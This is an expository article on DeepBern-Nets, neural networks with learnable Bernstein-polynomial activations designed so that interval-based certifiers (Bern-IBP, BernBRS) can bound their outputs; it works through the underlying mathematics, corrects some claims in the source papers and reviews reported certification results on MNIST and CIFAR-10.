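# DeepBern-Nets: neural networks with Bernstein polynomial activations, designed to be easier to certify

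## The problem of certifying a neural network

DeepBern-Nets are neural networks whose activation functions are learnable polynomials in Bernstein form. An ordinary network uses a fixed activation function, commonly the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which each neuron applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. In *DeepBern-Nets* (2023), Haitham Khedr and Yasser Shoukry of the University of California, Irvine, replaced this function so that they could compute reliable limits on the network's output with little computation. Their preprint dates from 22 May 2023, and they published a revised version in the proceedings of the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence in March 2024. *RampoNN* (2025) later used DeepBern-Nets in a search for cyber-kinetic vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses in software that can cause physical damage. In *BernBRS*, Albool and Shoukry (2026) study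 which inputs lead a DeepBern-Net to a given output.

Limits on the output matter because neural networks can fail on inputs that look harmless. A classifier may label a photograph correctly and then mislabel a copy in which every pixel has changed too slightly for a person to see. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation. Testing a few thousand altered copies cannot rule one out, because even a small image has far more possible alterations than any computer could check. Certification instead means proving that the output satisfies a stated property for every input in a given set.

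For a classifier, the property to certify is usually robustness around one input x. Here fᵢ(x) is the network's score for class i, t is the correct class, and ε is the perturbation radius, the largest change allowed to any single input value. The network is robust at x if fₜ(x′) > fᵢ(x′) for every other class i and every x′ whose values all lie within ε of those of x. A certifier can establish this without testing individual x′. It computes a lower bound L on fₜ over all such x′ and, for each other class i, an upper bound Uᵢ on fᵢ. If L − Uᵢ is positive for every i, no perturbation within that radius can change the predicted class. Otherwise, the network may still be robust, and the bounds may be too loose to prove it. Most of the technical work in the field goes into tightening these bounds while keeping the computation manageable.

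### Complete and incomplete certifiers

Given enough time, a complete certifier returns either a proof or a counterexample in every case. An incomplete certifier returns either a proof or "unknown", which gives no information about the network. Both are sound, meaning that they never prove a false property.

Complete certification takes a lot of computation for ReLU networks because of the function's shape. ReLU consists of two straight pieces, one for negative inputs and one for positive inputs. Once we know which piece each neuron is on, the whole network is a linear function and is easy to certify. But every neuron whose input can take either sign doubles the number of combinations, so 300 such neurons allow up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Clever algorithms skip most combinations, though not in every case. The problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve all instances in time polynomial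 in the size of the network unless P = NP. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) reports that Reluplex, an exact solver from 2017, could need several hours to find the smallest harmful perturbation of one input for a network of 300 neurons.

Tools have improved a great deal since then. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) ranked thirteen tools on standard hardware, and α,β-CROWN came first. It uses branch and bound, which means that it computes bounds quickly and, where they fail to decide a case, splits the case in two and bounds each half again. Ladner and colleagues still describe neural network verification as an open problem. Their ranking also gives a rough measure of what incomplete methods can do alone, since SuperSimple,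 a deliberately plain entry, came ninth. It looks for a counterexample, then tries two kinds of linear bound, and returns "unknown" if these steps don't settle the case.

### Two ways to compute bounds

The simplest incomplete method is interval bound propagation (IBP), which passes a lower and an upper limit for each neuron through the network, layer by layer. Suppose the values entering a layer lie between the vectors l and u, and the layer computes Wx + b. Split the weight matrix W into its positive entries W⁺ and its negative entries W⁻. The results then lie between

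W⁺l + W⁻u + b and W⁺u + W⁻l + b,

because a positive weight gives its smallest contribution at the lower limit and a negative weight at the upper one. ReLU never decreases, so applying it to both limits gives the limits after the activation. The whole computation costs only a small multiple of one ordinary run of the network.

Its weakness shows up in a network with two neurons. For x in [−1, 1], let

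y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

For x in [−1, 1], the network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes the absolute value of x, so the true range of y is [0, 1]. Interval bound propagation (IBP) first computes that x and −x both lie in [−1, 1], then that each ReLU gives a value in [0, 1], and finally that the sum lies in [0, 2]. The upper limit of 2 would require x to equal 1 and −1 at once. IBP cannot rule this out because it stores only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, and nothing about how the neurons depend on each other.

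The error compounds with depth. If a second layer computes ReLU(y − ½) + ReLU(½ − y), the distance of y from ½, its true range is [0, ½]. IBP starts from the inflated interval [0, 2] for y and again gets [0, 2]. This is four times as wide as the true range, up from twice as wide after the first layer.

CROWN, the method of Zhang and colleagues, keeps track of the dependence. It encloses each activation between two straight lines and carries these lines back to the input, so that the output ends up between two linear functions of x. For a ReLU whose input z ranges over [l, u] with l < 0 < u, the upper line joins the two end points of the graph:

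u(z − l)/(u − l).

The lower line is az, where a may be any slope from 0 to 1. In the example, the upper lines are (x + 1)/2 for the first neuron and (1 − x)/2 for the second, which sum to 1 because x cancels. With a = 0, both lower lines are 0 and sum to 0. CROWN therefore gives [0, 1], the exact range. Zhang and colleagues' rule for choosing the slope would set a = 1 here, making the lower lines x and −x, which also sum to 0.

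Bounds are not usually this exact. For example, ReLU(x) − x/2 on the same interval equals |x|/2, so its minimum is 0. Its lower line is x/2 with a = 1 and −x/2 with a = 0, and both give a lower bound of −½. The refinement α-CROWN tunes the slopes by gradient ascent to make the bounds as tight as possible. Here this would give a = ½ and the true minimum of 0.

The extra precision requires more computation. Zhang and colleagues put the running time of CROWN at the order of m²n³ for a network of m layers with n neurons each, because CROWN carries the lines for every layer back to the input. They could still bound a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on a single processor core. α-CROWN repeats the computation many times.

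### Attacks, training and controlled systems

Bounds never underestimate the worst case, but projected gradient descent (PGD) can. PGD is an attack that changes the input step by step in the direction that most increases the network's error. After each step, it moves any value that has changed by more than ε back to that limit. A successful attack disproves robustness by producing a counterexample, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the network is robust. Developers also use PGD to train networks on the perturbed inputs it finds.

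Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which a certifier proves that no perturbation within ε changes the answer. It depends on both the certifier and the network, so a low figure may reflect loose bounds rather than a fragile classifier. The network's true robustness lies between its certified accuracy and the share of inputs it still classifies correctly under a PGD attack.

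That gap can be wide. Khedr and Shoukry cite earlier surveys in which most certifiers struggled with ReLU networks trained with PGD, even though these networks resist attacks well. The competition's vision transformer benchmark is drawn from this gap. The α,β-CROWN team built it by discarding every image on which a strong PGD attack succeeded or which a basic CROWN-like method could easily certify, and keeping a sample of the rest.

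Certified training tries to close the gap from the network's side. The training loss includes a computed bound on the worst case within ε, so that the network learns weights for which the bounds come out tight. Khedr and Shoukry use the weighted sum

(1 − λ) · (loss on the original input) + λ · (loss on the bounded worst case),

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between ordinary accuracy and provable robustness. The computer has to produce the bound again at every training step, which favours methods that are cheap.

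Besides checking robustness, certifiers can check which states a drone or a car can get into when a network steers it. The reachable set is the set of all states that a controlled system can get to from a given set of starting states. Certifiers compute an enclosure of this set one time step at a time, using each enclosure as the starting set for the next step. Slack in an early enclosure therefore carries over into all later ones, and a loose method may be unable to rule out a collision that could never happen.

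### From bounding ReLU networks to replacing ReLU

The idea of using Bernstein polynomials came out of this last setting. Before DeepBern-Nets, the same group built *BERN-NN* (Fatnassi, Khedr, Yamamoto and Shoukry, 2022), a tool for existing ReLU networks. BERN-NN encloses a ReLU between curves instead of the straight lines that CROWN uses. The upper curve is a Bernstein polynomial whose coefficients are the values of ReLU at evenly spaced points of the interval, and the lower curve is the same polynomial shifted down until it touches ReLU at zero. With degree 1, the upper curve is CROWN's upper line, and higher degrees follow ReLU more closely. BERN-NN uses the Bernstein form because the smallest and largest coefficients of such a polynomial enclose its range, so there is no need to search for its extreme values.

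On the interval [−6, 10], Fatnassi and Yamamoto report an area of 37.5 between the two curves at degree 2 and 16.9 at degree 8, against 80 for a pair of straight lines. This comparison somewhat overstates the curves' advantage, because the figure of 80 assumes a lower line with slope 0. CROWN's own rule would choose slope 1 on this interval, giving an area of 48, which is still larger than the area between the curves.

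The larger difficulty is the size of the polynomials. BERN-NN substitutes the polynomials of one layer into those of the next, so their degrees multiply. With curves of degree 2, ten hidden layers produce polynomials of degree 1,024. The tool can stop this growth by falling back to straight lines at regular intervals, but it loses some precision. It also stores one coefficient for every combination of powers of the inputs, and the number of coefficients grows exponentially with the number of inputs. This is manageable for a controller with five inputs but not for an image of 784 pixels, since even polynomials of degree 1 in each pixel would need 2⁷⁸⁴ coefficients.

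In 2024 *BERN-NN-IBF*, by Fatnassi, Feeney and colleagues, eased the problem by storing the polynomials more compactly and using a better lower curve. With 10 gigabytes of graphics memory, the original BERN-NN ran out of space at 6 inputs, while the new version reached 25. With 20 gigabytes, the limits were 8 and 47. On six benchmark controllers, BERN-NN-IBF was faster than α-CROWN in five cases and gave tighter bounds in four. Fatnassi and colleagues write that it "invariably provided the most accurate bounds", but in their table its bounds were the tightest on only three of the six controllers. α-CROWN's were the tightest on two and the original BERN-NN's on one, so curved bounds are not always tighter than straight ones after passing through a whole network.

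BERN-NN approximates ReLU with a Bernstein polynomial, which introduces error at every neuron. DeepBern-Nets avoid this error by using the polynomial itself as the activation, and its coefficients bound the neuron's output directly. They also remove the need to carry polynomials of growing degree through the network, because an adapted form of IBP, Bern-IBP, can pass plain intervals from layer to layer. Khedr and Shoukry call the approach "Design-for-Certifiability" because they change the network so that a simple certifier does better, rather than building a better certifier for existing networks. This moves part of the computational effort from certification to training.

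The change limits Bern-IBP to networks trained with Bernstein activations, whereas BERN-NN and CROWN can bound existing ReLU networks. One way to apply Bern-IBP to an existing model is to train a Bernstein network to imitate it, as Albool and Shoukry did with part of the language model TinyBERT. The guarantees then apply to the Bernstein network, and only tests show how closely it matches the original.

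## What the mathematics guarantees

Textbooks usually write a polynomial as a sum of powers, such as x³ + x² − x + 1. In Bernstein form, the same polynomial becomes a weighted sum of n + 1 fixed basis functions on a chosen interval [l, u]. The k-th basis function, for k from 0 to n, is

bₖ(z) = C(n, k) · (z − l)ᵏ · (u − z)ⁿ⁻ᵏ / (u − l)ⁿ,

where C(n, k) is the binomial coefficient. The activation of a neuron in a DeepBern-Net is

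σ(z) = c₀b₀(z) + c₁b₁(z) + … + cₙbₙ(z).

Each neuron has its own Bernstein coefficients c₀ to cₙ, and training adjusts them along with the weights. The designer chooses the degree n beforehand.

On [l, u], the basis functions are nonnegative and sum to 1, so σ(z) is a weighted average of the coefficients. All the weight is on c₀ at z = l and on cₙ at z = u, so σ(l) = c₀ and σ(u) = cₙ. The basis function bₖ peaks k/n of the way from l to u, so cₖ affects the curve most near that point. Outside the interval, some basis functions are negative, and σ(z) is no longer a weighted average of the coefficients. Each neuron's interval must therefore contain every value the neuron can receive.

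### A training step

Khedr and Shoukry recompute these intervals at every training step. They start from known limits on the network's input, for example 0 and 1 for each pixel, and pass them through the layers. At a linear layer they apply ordinary IBP. At a Bernstein layer, each neuron stores the incoming limits as its l and u, and its smallest and largest coefficients become the limits for the next layer. The usual forward pass then computes the network's output on the training examples, and the backward pass updates the weights and coefficients.

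Suppose a first neuron receives 2x − 1 with x in [0, 1], so it stores the interval [−1, 1]. If its coefficients are 0.2, −0.1 and 0.5, its output y lies between −0.1 and 0.5. A second neuron that receives 1 − 2y then stores [0, 1.2].

The same coefficients give a different function when the interval changes. With degree 1 and coefficients 0 and 1, the activation is z on [0, 1] but z/2 on [0, 2]. An update to an early layer can change the intervals in later layers, which stretches or compresses their activations. The printed algorithm stores the intervals before it updates the weights, so the bounds must be computed once more after the last update for the stored intervals to match the final network.

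Because the output limits depend only on the coefficients, a wide incoming interval doesn't make the outgoing one wider. However, the values a neuron receives may fill only a small part of its interval. Albool and Shoukry quantify this for the first layer. For inputs spread uniformly and independently over a box with d dimensions, the interval is between √12 and √(12d) times as wide as the standard deviation of the values. With normally distributed weights and 784 inputs, the ratio is about 77, so nearly all values fall within about a tenth of the interval. This figure is only a rough guide for real images, because their pixels vary together, but a polynomial of low degree can bend very little over such a small part of the interval.

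### Range enclosure and subdivision

A weighted average can't be smaller than the smallest number in it or larger than the largest. This gives the first property that certification needs, range enclosure:

min(c₀, …, cₙ) ≤ σ(z) ≤ max(c₀, …, cₙ) for every z in [l, u].

Finding the two limits takes a number of operations proportional to n. Bern-IBP needs almost no further computation to check a property of the whole input domain, such as "the output is always positive", because training has already set the coefficients. If the network ends in a Bernstein activation, Bern-IBP checks whether that activation's smallest coefficient is positive, and returns "unknown" if it isn't. The smallest coefficient can be a loose lower bound on the output, because the last neuron may never receive an input near the low point of its curve.

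Robustness concerns only the inputs within the perturbation radius ε of one example. For these inputs, a neuron receives values from a narrower interval inside [l, u], so the original coefficients would give needlessly wide limits. The second property, subdivision, supplies the coefficients of the same polynomial on part of its interval. It uses de Casteljau's algorithm, which repeatedly takes weighted averages of neighbouring coefficients. To cut [l, u] at a point α, the algorithm sets τ = (α − l)/(u − l) and replaces each neighbouring pair a, b with (1 − τ)a + τb, which produces a new row with one fewer number. It repeats this until one number remains, which is σ(α). The first number of each row, read from the top row down, gives the coefficients on [l, α], and the last number of each row, read from the bottom row up, gives those on [α, u].

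Khedr and Shoukry illustrate both properties with f(x) = x³ + x² − x + 1. On [0, 1] its coefficients are 1, 2/3, 2/3 and 2, so f lies between 2/3 and 2. The upper limit is exact, because f(1) = 2. The true minimum is 22/27, or about 0.815, at x = 1/3. To bound f on [0.6, 0.8], first cut at 0.6:

(1, 0.667, 0.667, 2) → (0.8, 0.667, 1.467) → (0.72, 1.147) → 0.976.

The coefficients on [0.6, 1] are 0.976, 1.147, 1.467 and 2. Cutting this interval at its midpoint gives 0.976, 1.061, 1.184 and 1.352 on [0.6, 0.8]. These increase from first to last, so the smallest is f(0.6) and the largest is f(0.8), and the computed range is exact. (The preprint lists the last four coefficients in reverse order, which doesn't affect the bounds.)

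Interval arithmetic that treats each power of x separately gives looser bounds. On [0.6, 0.8], its lower bound combines the smallest x³ and x², which occur at 0.6, with the smallest −x, which occurs at 0.8.

| Method | Range of f on [0, 1] | Range of f on [0.6, 0.8] |
|---|---|---|
| True range | [0.815, 2] | [0.976, 1.352] |
| Bernstein coefficients | [0.667, 2] | [0.976, 1.352] |
| Interval arithmetic, term by term | [0, 3] | [0.776, 1.552] |

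For a small region, Bern-IBP applies this procedure layer by layer. It uses IBP to pass the input limits through the first linear or convolutional layer, which gives each neuron a local interval. It then subdivides twice to get the coefficients on that interval and passes their minimum and maximum to the next layer. Subdivision takes on the order of n² operations per neuron. Every new coefficient is an average of the old ones, so the local limits are never wider than those for the whole domain.

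### Where the guarantee stops

The bounds that Bern-IBP computes are always valid, but they are not guaranteed to be tight. One source of looseness is bounding a polynomial by its smallest and largest Bernstein coefficients. On [−1, 1], the function z² has the degree-2 coefficients 1, −1 and 1, so the computed range is [−1, 1], twice as wide as the true range of [0, 1]. Writing z² with degree 4 gives the coefficients 1, 0, −1/3, 0 and 1, which raises the lower bound to −1/3. Splitting the interval at z = 0 removes the error entirely, because z² is monotone on each half.

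The linear layers add further slack, which subdivision doesn't address. Suppose two neurons receive the same value in [0.6, 0.8], both apply the cubic f from the example, and the next layer subtracts one output from the other. The result is always 0. Bern-IBP computes the exact range of each neuron, [0.976, 1.352], but doesn't account for the two outputs being equal, so it bounds the difference by ±0.376. CROWN-style bounds, which Albool and Shoukry later adapted to Bernstein activations in BernBRS, can track such dependence.

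Enclosure therefore can't by itself make a DeepBern-Net easier to certify than a ReLU network. Plain IBP already gives the exact range of a single ReLU, and Bern-IBP can at best match this for a single neuron. In both kinds of network, interval propagation through the linear layers loses the same information about dependence between neurons. Enclosure and subdivision do prove that Bern-IBP avoids much of the slack that ordinary interval arithmetic would add when evaluating a polynomial. Training might still produce Bernstein networks whose intervals stay narrower than those of comparable ReLU networks, but that has to be tested experimentally.

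### The slope of the activation

Polynomial activations have a reputation for unstable training. The slope of zⁿ is nzⁿ⁻¹, which for n = 10 and z = 2 is already 5,120. The backward pass multiplies such slopes across layers, and the resulting gradients can grow until training breaks down. In the published version of their paper, Khedr and Shoukry state as Proposition 1 that Bernstein activations escape this problem. The proposition makes two claims:

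|dσ/dz| ≤ 2n · max|cₖ| and |dσ/dcₖ| ≤ 1.

The second claim is correct, since the derivative with respect to cₖ is the basis function bₖ, which lies between 0 and 1. The first is false for intervals narrower than 1. Take n = 1, the interval [0, 0.1] and coefficients 0 and 1. The activation is then 10z, with slope 10, whereas the proposition allows at most 2. The proof uses a formula for the derivative that holds on [0, 1] and omits the factor 1/(u − l) that other intervals require. BernBRS gives the formula in full:

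σ′(z) = n/(u − l) · Σ (cₖ₊₁ − cₖ) · bₖ(z),

where the sum runs from k = 0 to n − 1 and the basis functions have degree n − 1. The corrected bound is 2n · max|cₖ| / (u − l).

The error matters less for the network as a whole than it might seem from the example. An interval of [0, 0.1] could come from an input in [0, 1] and a weight of 0.1. The small weight cancels the steep slope, and the output changes by only 1 as the input crosses its whole range. More generally, the factor 1/(u − l) offsets the size of the incoming weights, because larger weights also widen the interval. If training treats l and u as constants, the gradient with respect to the weight is not offset in this way, and in the example it still contains the factor of 10.

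### Stabilized training in 2026

Slopes can also be too small, and then the gradient fades before it reaches the early layers. The first version of *Exponential Approximation Rates and Parameter Efficiency of Learnable Bernstein Activations* (Albool, Gamal El-Din and colleagues, February 2026) changes the training to prevent this. Every neuron uses a fixed input interval, such as [−3, 3], instead of one derived from the layers before it. Batch normalization first brings a neuron's inputs to a common scale by shifting and rescaling them using their mean and standard deviation over a batch of examples. Clamping then moves any value outside the interval to its nearest end.

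The coefficients also have to increase. Albool and colleagues pass free parameters through the Softplus function, ln(1 + eˣ), which is always positive, so that each coefficient exceeds the one before it by at least a margin δ. The derivative formula then gives a lower bound on the slope. Since σ′(z) is a weighted average of the steps cₖ₊₁ − cₖ, multiplied by n/(u − l),

σ′(z) ≥ nδ/(u − l).

For n = 9 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.015 on [−3, 3] and 0.009 on [−5, 5].

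The theorem also covers decreasing coefficients, but all of a neuron's steps must have the same sign. With coefficients 0, 1 and 0, each step has size 1, but the curve rises and then falls, so its slope is zero at the midpoint. The bound applies only inside the interval. Outside it, values are clamped, so small changes to them don't affect the output and the slope is zero. If the normalized values followed a standard normal distribution, about 0.3% of them would fall outside [−3, 3].

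Even where it applies, the bound is too small to prevent vanishing gradients in a deep network. Fifty slopes of 0.015 multiply to about 10⁻⁹¹, although the weights and batch normalization also scale the gradient. Measurements provide better evidence. Albool and colleagues trained 50-layer networks on HIGGS, a set of simulated particle collisions, and counted neurons whose gradient was below 10⁻⁷. In almost all layers, fewer than 5% of the Bernstein neurons fell below this threshold. In ReLU networks with residual connections, which let the signal bypass layers, about half did.

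Increasing coefficients also help with certification because they stay in increasing order after subdivision, which lets Bern-IBP get the exact range of every neuron on every interval. Evaluating the activation at the two ends of the interval, as IBP does for ReLU, would give the same range. But increasing coefficients limit the shapes an activation can take. In a revised version of their paper, Albool and colleagues show a single neuron separating four clusters of points arranged in a checkerboard by learning a parabola, which an increasing activation can't form.

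The lower bound still allows steep slopes because a step can be arbitrarily large. For one group of networks in BernBRS, Albool and Shoukry limited the steps from both sides, to between 0.25/n and 4/n on the interval [−5, 5]. This keeps every slope between 0.025 and 0.4. These networks have no batch normalization. A penalty during training discourages values outside the interval, but it applies only to the training data, so it doesn't guarantee that other inputs will produce values inside the interval.

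### How closely a DeepBern-Net can fit a function

The 2026 paper also contains a theorem about what DeepBern-Nets can represent. Degrees multiply from layer to layer, as in BERN-NN. As long as all values stay inside their intervals, a network with L layers computes a polynomial of degree at most nᴸ in its inputs. Jackson's inequality, a classical result in approximation theory, says how well the best polynomial of a given degree can fit a continuous function f. Inserting the degree nᴸ, Albool and colleagues conclude that some DeepBern-Net N satisfies

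max |N(x) − f(x)| ≤ C · ω(1/nᴸ).

Here C depends only on the number of inputs, and ω(h) is the largest change in f between two points at most h apart. If f has bounded slope, the error shrinks exponentially with depth, in proportion to n⁻ᴸ.

The theorem assumes that the network can represent the best polynomial of degree nᴸ. For most functions, a network of moderate size can't. With n = 3 and L = 10, the degree is 59,049, and a general polynomial of that degree in one variable has 59,050 free coefficients. A network with ten layers of ten neurons has about 1,400 parameters, so it can produce only a tiny fraction of these polynomials. Albool and colleagues acknowledge that the network covers only part of the polynomial space, but they assume that this part contains the best polynomial for the functions of interest, such as compositions of simpler functions.

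Albool and colleagues compare their rate with one that Dmitry Yarotsky proved for ReLU networks in 2018, which gives an error of order ω((W²L²)^(−1/d)) for width W, depth L and d inputs. Yarotsky's error bound shrinks far more slowly with depth, but it holds for every continuous function on a bounded domain. The Bernstein rate holds only for functions that meet the assumption, and Albool and colleagues give no test for whether a function does.

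## Tests of bounding methods on the same network

Range enclosure and subdivision guarantee that Bern-IBP's bounds are valid, but only measurements can show how tight the bounds are on trained networks. The most direct test is to bound the same network with two methods. The network's true worst case is the same for both, so the method that gives the higher lower bound is tighter. This test can't show whether a different network, such as one with ReLU activations, would have been easier to certify.

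Khedr and Shoukry ran this test on convolutional networks that they had trained with PGD to classify images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles). For comparison, they used the generic IBP in auto_LiRPA, the library that computes bounds inside α,β-CROWN. Xu, Shi and colleagues built the library to derive bounds automatically for any network expressible as a graph of simple operations (*Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, 2020).

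### Robustness margins

For each test image, Khedr and Shoukry computed a robustness margin, which is the lower bound on the correct class's score minus the highest upper bound on any other class's score. A positive margin therefore proves robustness. The table gives mean margins on MNIST for one architecture with five Bernstein layers.

| Degree | IBP, ε = 0.001 | Bern-IBP, ε = 0.001 | IBP, ε = 0.01 | Bern-IBP, ε = 0.01 | IBP, ε = 0.1 | Bern-IBP, ε = 0.1 |
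|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.25 | 6.44 | −23.75 | 0.33 | −48.10 | 0.02 |
| 3 | −31.35 | 6.91 | −145.52 | −0.30 | −2.16 × 10⁸ | −104.32 |
| 4 | −109.46 | 6.75 | −1,779.87 | −0.33 | −2.53 × 10²¹ | −8.36 |
| 5 | −410.41 | 6.94 | −2.65 × 10³¹ | 2.67 | −∞ | −7.69 |
| 6 | −2,429.93 | 7.05 | −∞ | 1.13 | −∞ | −42.75 |

Generic IBP still works at degree 2 and the smallest radius, where its median margin of 3.38 means it certified at least half the images. At degree 6, it is useless even at the smallest radius.

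The degree matters so much because generic IBP has a rule for ReLU but not for Bernstein polynomials, so it has to bound the polynomial one multiplication and one addition at a time. To bound a product, interval arithmetic multiplies the end points of the two intervals in all four combinations and keeps the smallest and largest results. This treats the factors as independent, but the factors z − l and u − z in a basis function always add up to u − l, so they can't both be large. As a result, interval arithmetic bounds the basis function bₖ on [l, u] by the binomial coefficient C(n, k). These bounds sum to 2ⁿ, which is 4 at degree 2 and 64 at degree 6, although the basis functions themselves sum to 1.

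The bounds are also loose on smaller intervals. On [0.6, 0.8], evaluating the Bernstein form of the cubic f from the previous section this way gives the range [0.632, 1.856]. That is more than three times as wide as the true range of [0.976, 1.352], and wider than the [0.776, 1.552] that interval arithmetic gives for the same cubic written in powers of x.

The error then grows with each layer. An inflated interval can extend far beyond the interval stored in the next neuron, and outside it a polynomial of degree n grows like the n-th power of its input. As a rough guide, an interval ten times too wide becomes 10⁶ times too wide after one layer of degree 6 and 10³⁶ times after two. At degree 2, the factors are 10² and 10⁴. The largest single-precision number is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so the entries of −∞ are probably overflows. Bern-IBP avoids this because its local limits always stay inside the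 stored ones.

The comparison therefore measures the value of giving the polynomial its own bounding rule, but it is little evidence of how Bern-IBP would do against a good alternative. Xu and colleagues themselves warned that IBP bounds "can be very loose". The library's documentation, auto_LiRPA's *Examples*, describes an adversarially trained network on which IBP is usually very loose, CROWN gives reasonably tight bounds almost instantly, and α-CROWN gives the tightest bounds within a few seconds.

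Abad Rocamora, Sahin and colleagues (2022), who are outside the Irvine group, also found that IBP gives loose bounds on polynomials. In *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks*, they studied networks that multiply their hidden values together instead of using activation functions. To bound such a network from below on a box of inputs, they add the term α · Σ(zᵢ − lᵢ)(zᵢ − uᵢ), which is never positive inside the box, to the network's output. If α is large enough, the resulting function is convex, so gradient descent can find its minimum, which is a valid lower bound for the network. They report much tighter bounds than IBP gives. Khedr and Shoukry cite this work but did not test its method on their networks.

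Bern-IBP's margins are also less uniform than Khedr and Shoukry's description suggests. They write that its bounds "remain precise even for higher-order Bernstein activations or larger values of ϵ". At ε = 0.1, however, the largest margin for any test image was −76 at degree 3 and −19 at degree 6, so Bern-IBP certified no test images on either network. The appendix has no PGD results to compare with the margins, so some of this may be because the networks really are fragile. The mean margins at ε = 0.001 are also hard to compare across degrees, because each degree is a different network, and a network that produces larger scores has larger margins without being more robust.

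### Certified accuracy

Khedr and Shoukry also report certified accuracy for four architectures, along with the PGD cap, which is the share of images that a 100-step PGD attack failed to break. Generic IBP certified 0% of the images in all ten rows.

| Network | Accuracy without attack | ε | Certified by Bern-IBP | PGD cap | Bern-IBP run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, degree 4, 190,426 parameters | 97.2% | 0.01 | 88.69% | 95.97% | 1.43 s |
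| | | 0.03 | 72.12% | 92.53% | 1.42 s |
| | | 0.1 | 65.22% | 75.27% | 1.39 s |
| MNIST, degree 2, 905,882 parameters | 97.1% | 0.01 | 80.21% | 95.42% | 2.07 s |
| | | 0.03 | 56.49% | 90.57% | 2.11 s |
| | | 0.1 | 72.35% | 78.60% | 1.97 s |
| CIFAR-10, degree 6, 258,626 parameters | 46.8% | 1/255 | 27.74% | 33.53% | 1.82 s |
| | | 2/255 | 33.49% | 35.81% | 1.83 s |
| CIFAR-10, degree 4, 1,235,994 parameters | 54.7% | 1/255 | 28.55% | 42.86% | 4.45 s |
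| | | 2/255 | 14.70% | 36.73% | 4.33 s |

Bern-IBP certified 56 to 89% of the MNIST images and 15 to 33% of the CIFAR-10 images. It took 1.4 to 4.5 seconds on one graphics card and was faster than generic IBP in every row. The gap between its certified accuracy and the PGD upper bound ranged from 2 percentage points on the smaller CIFAR-10 network at a perturbation size of 2/255 to 34 points on the larger MNIST network at 0.03. In the second case, about a third of the test images were neither certified by Bern-IBP nor broken by PGD. A tighter certifier might prove many of them robust, or a stronger attack might break them.

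The two CIFAR-10 architectures also classify only 46.8% and 54.7% of the images correctly without any attack, and certified accuracy can't exceed those figures.

Some of the figures can't come from a single network. On the smaller CIFAR-10 architecture, certified accuracy rises from 27.74% at 1/255 to 33.49% at 2/255. Every perturbation allowed at the smaller radius is also allowed at the larger one, and Bern-IBP's intervals can only widen as the radius grows, so a fixed network's certified accuracy could only fall or stay the same. The PGD cap also rises, from 33.53% to 35.81%. A weaker attack could explain that rise, but not the one in certified accuracy. The same pattern appears on the larger MNIST architecture between 0.03 and 0.1, and in the margins at degree 2, where Bern-IBP's mean rises from −4.39 at ε = 0.04 to 0.02 at ε = 0.1.

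Khedr and Shoukry probably trained a separate network for each radius. If so, the comparison between the two methods is still valid, because both bounded the same network within each row. But the rows then don't show how one network's certified accuracy declines with ε, and the single figure for accuracy without attack can't be right for every network in its group.

### Straight lines from Bernstein coefficients

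CROWN-style bounds can track some of the dependence between neurons that Bern-IBP ignores, but they need a straight line above each activation and another below it. In BernBRS, Albool and Shoukry get these lines from the Bernstein coefficients.

Let c₀′ to cₙ′ be a neuron's coefficients on its local interval [p, q], and let s be any slope. The Bernstein coefficients of the line sz are its values at n + 1 evenly spaced points, ξₖ = p + (q − p)k/n. The differences

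eₖ = cₖ′ − sξₖ

are therefore the Bernstein coefficients of σ(z) − sz, and range enclosure gives

sz + min eₖ ≤ σ(z) ≤ sz + max eₖ.

BernBRS uses the slope of the secant, the line that joins the two end points of the curve.

For the cubic f on [0.6, 0.8], the coefficients are 0.976, 1.061, 1.184 and 1.352, and the secant slope is 0.376/0.2 = 1.88. Subtracting 1.88 times the points 0.6, 0.667, 0.733 and 0.8 from them in order leaves −0.152, −0.192, −0.195 and −0.152, so f(z) lies between 1.88z − 0.195 and 1.88z − 0.152. When the next layer subtracts one copy of this neuron from another, the 1.88z terms cancel, and the bound on the difference shrinks from ±0.376 to about ±0.043, while the true difference is 0. By default, BernBRS also cuts the interval in half and computes the offsets on each half with the same slope, which tightens the bound to about ±0.031.

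The lines give much tighter bounds on smaller intervals, because the distance between them falls with the square of the interval's width. On [0.6, 0.7], half the original interval, the basic formula bounds the difference by ±0.010, compared with ±0.157 using intervals alone.

Since the two lines around each neuron are parallel, carrying them back to the input gives upper and lower bounds with the same slopes, so the gap between the bounds is the same for every input in the region. The gap is the sum of the neurons' contributions, and each contribution is the distance between that neuron's lines times the absolute value of their coefficient in the output bound. Albool and Shoukry can therefore calculate exactly how much each neuron adds, and they use this to decide where to refine the bounds.

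### Searching backwards from an output

BernBRS estimates the backward reachable set rather than certifying robustness. This set contains all inputs in a given box that lead to a chosen set of outputs. For a robot, it could be every state from which the robot will fall under its controller. The exact set usually has a complicated shape, so BernBRS computes an inner approximation, in which every input provably leads to the chosen outputs, and an outer approximation, which provably contains every input that does.

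The search keeps a list of regions, each defined by a box of inputs and an interval for every neuron. For each region, BernBRS computes the linear bounds on the output. It adds the region to both sets if the bounds prove that all inputs reach the target, and discards it if they prove that none do. Otherwise, it shrinks the region by working backwards from the target to rule out neuron values that cannot lead to it. It then splits what remains or, once the budget runs out, adds the parts for which the bounds are conclusive.

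Splitting every input is impractical for images, because halving each of 784 pixels once would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. BernBRS can split the intervals of neurons instead. A neuron's values usually fill only a small central part of its interval, so BernBRS estimates this part from random samples and cuts off the two nearly empty ends. Restricting p neurons one after another creates at most 2p + 1 regions, whereas combining three pieces for each neuron would create 3ᵖ. BernBRS keeps the ends it cuts off as separate regions, so a poor estimate slows the search but doesn't invalidate the result.

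Albool and Shoukry first checked the method on random, untrained networks with two inputs, where they could compute the true set on a fine grid. In 859 runs they found no input on the wrong side of either approximation.

### The comparison with a CROWN-based method

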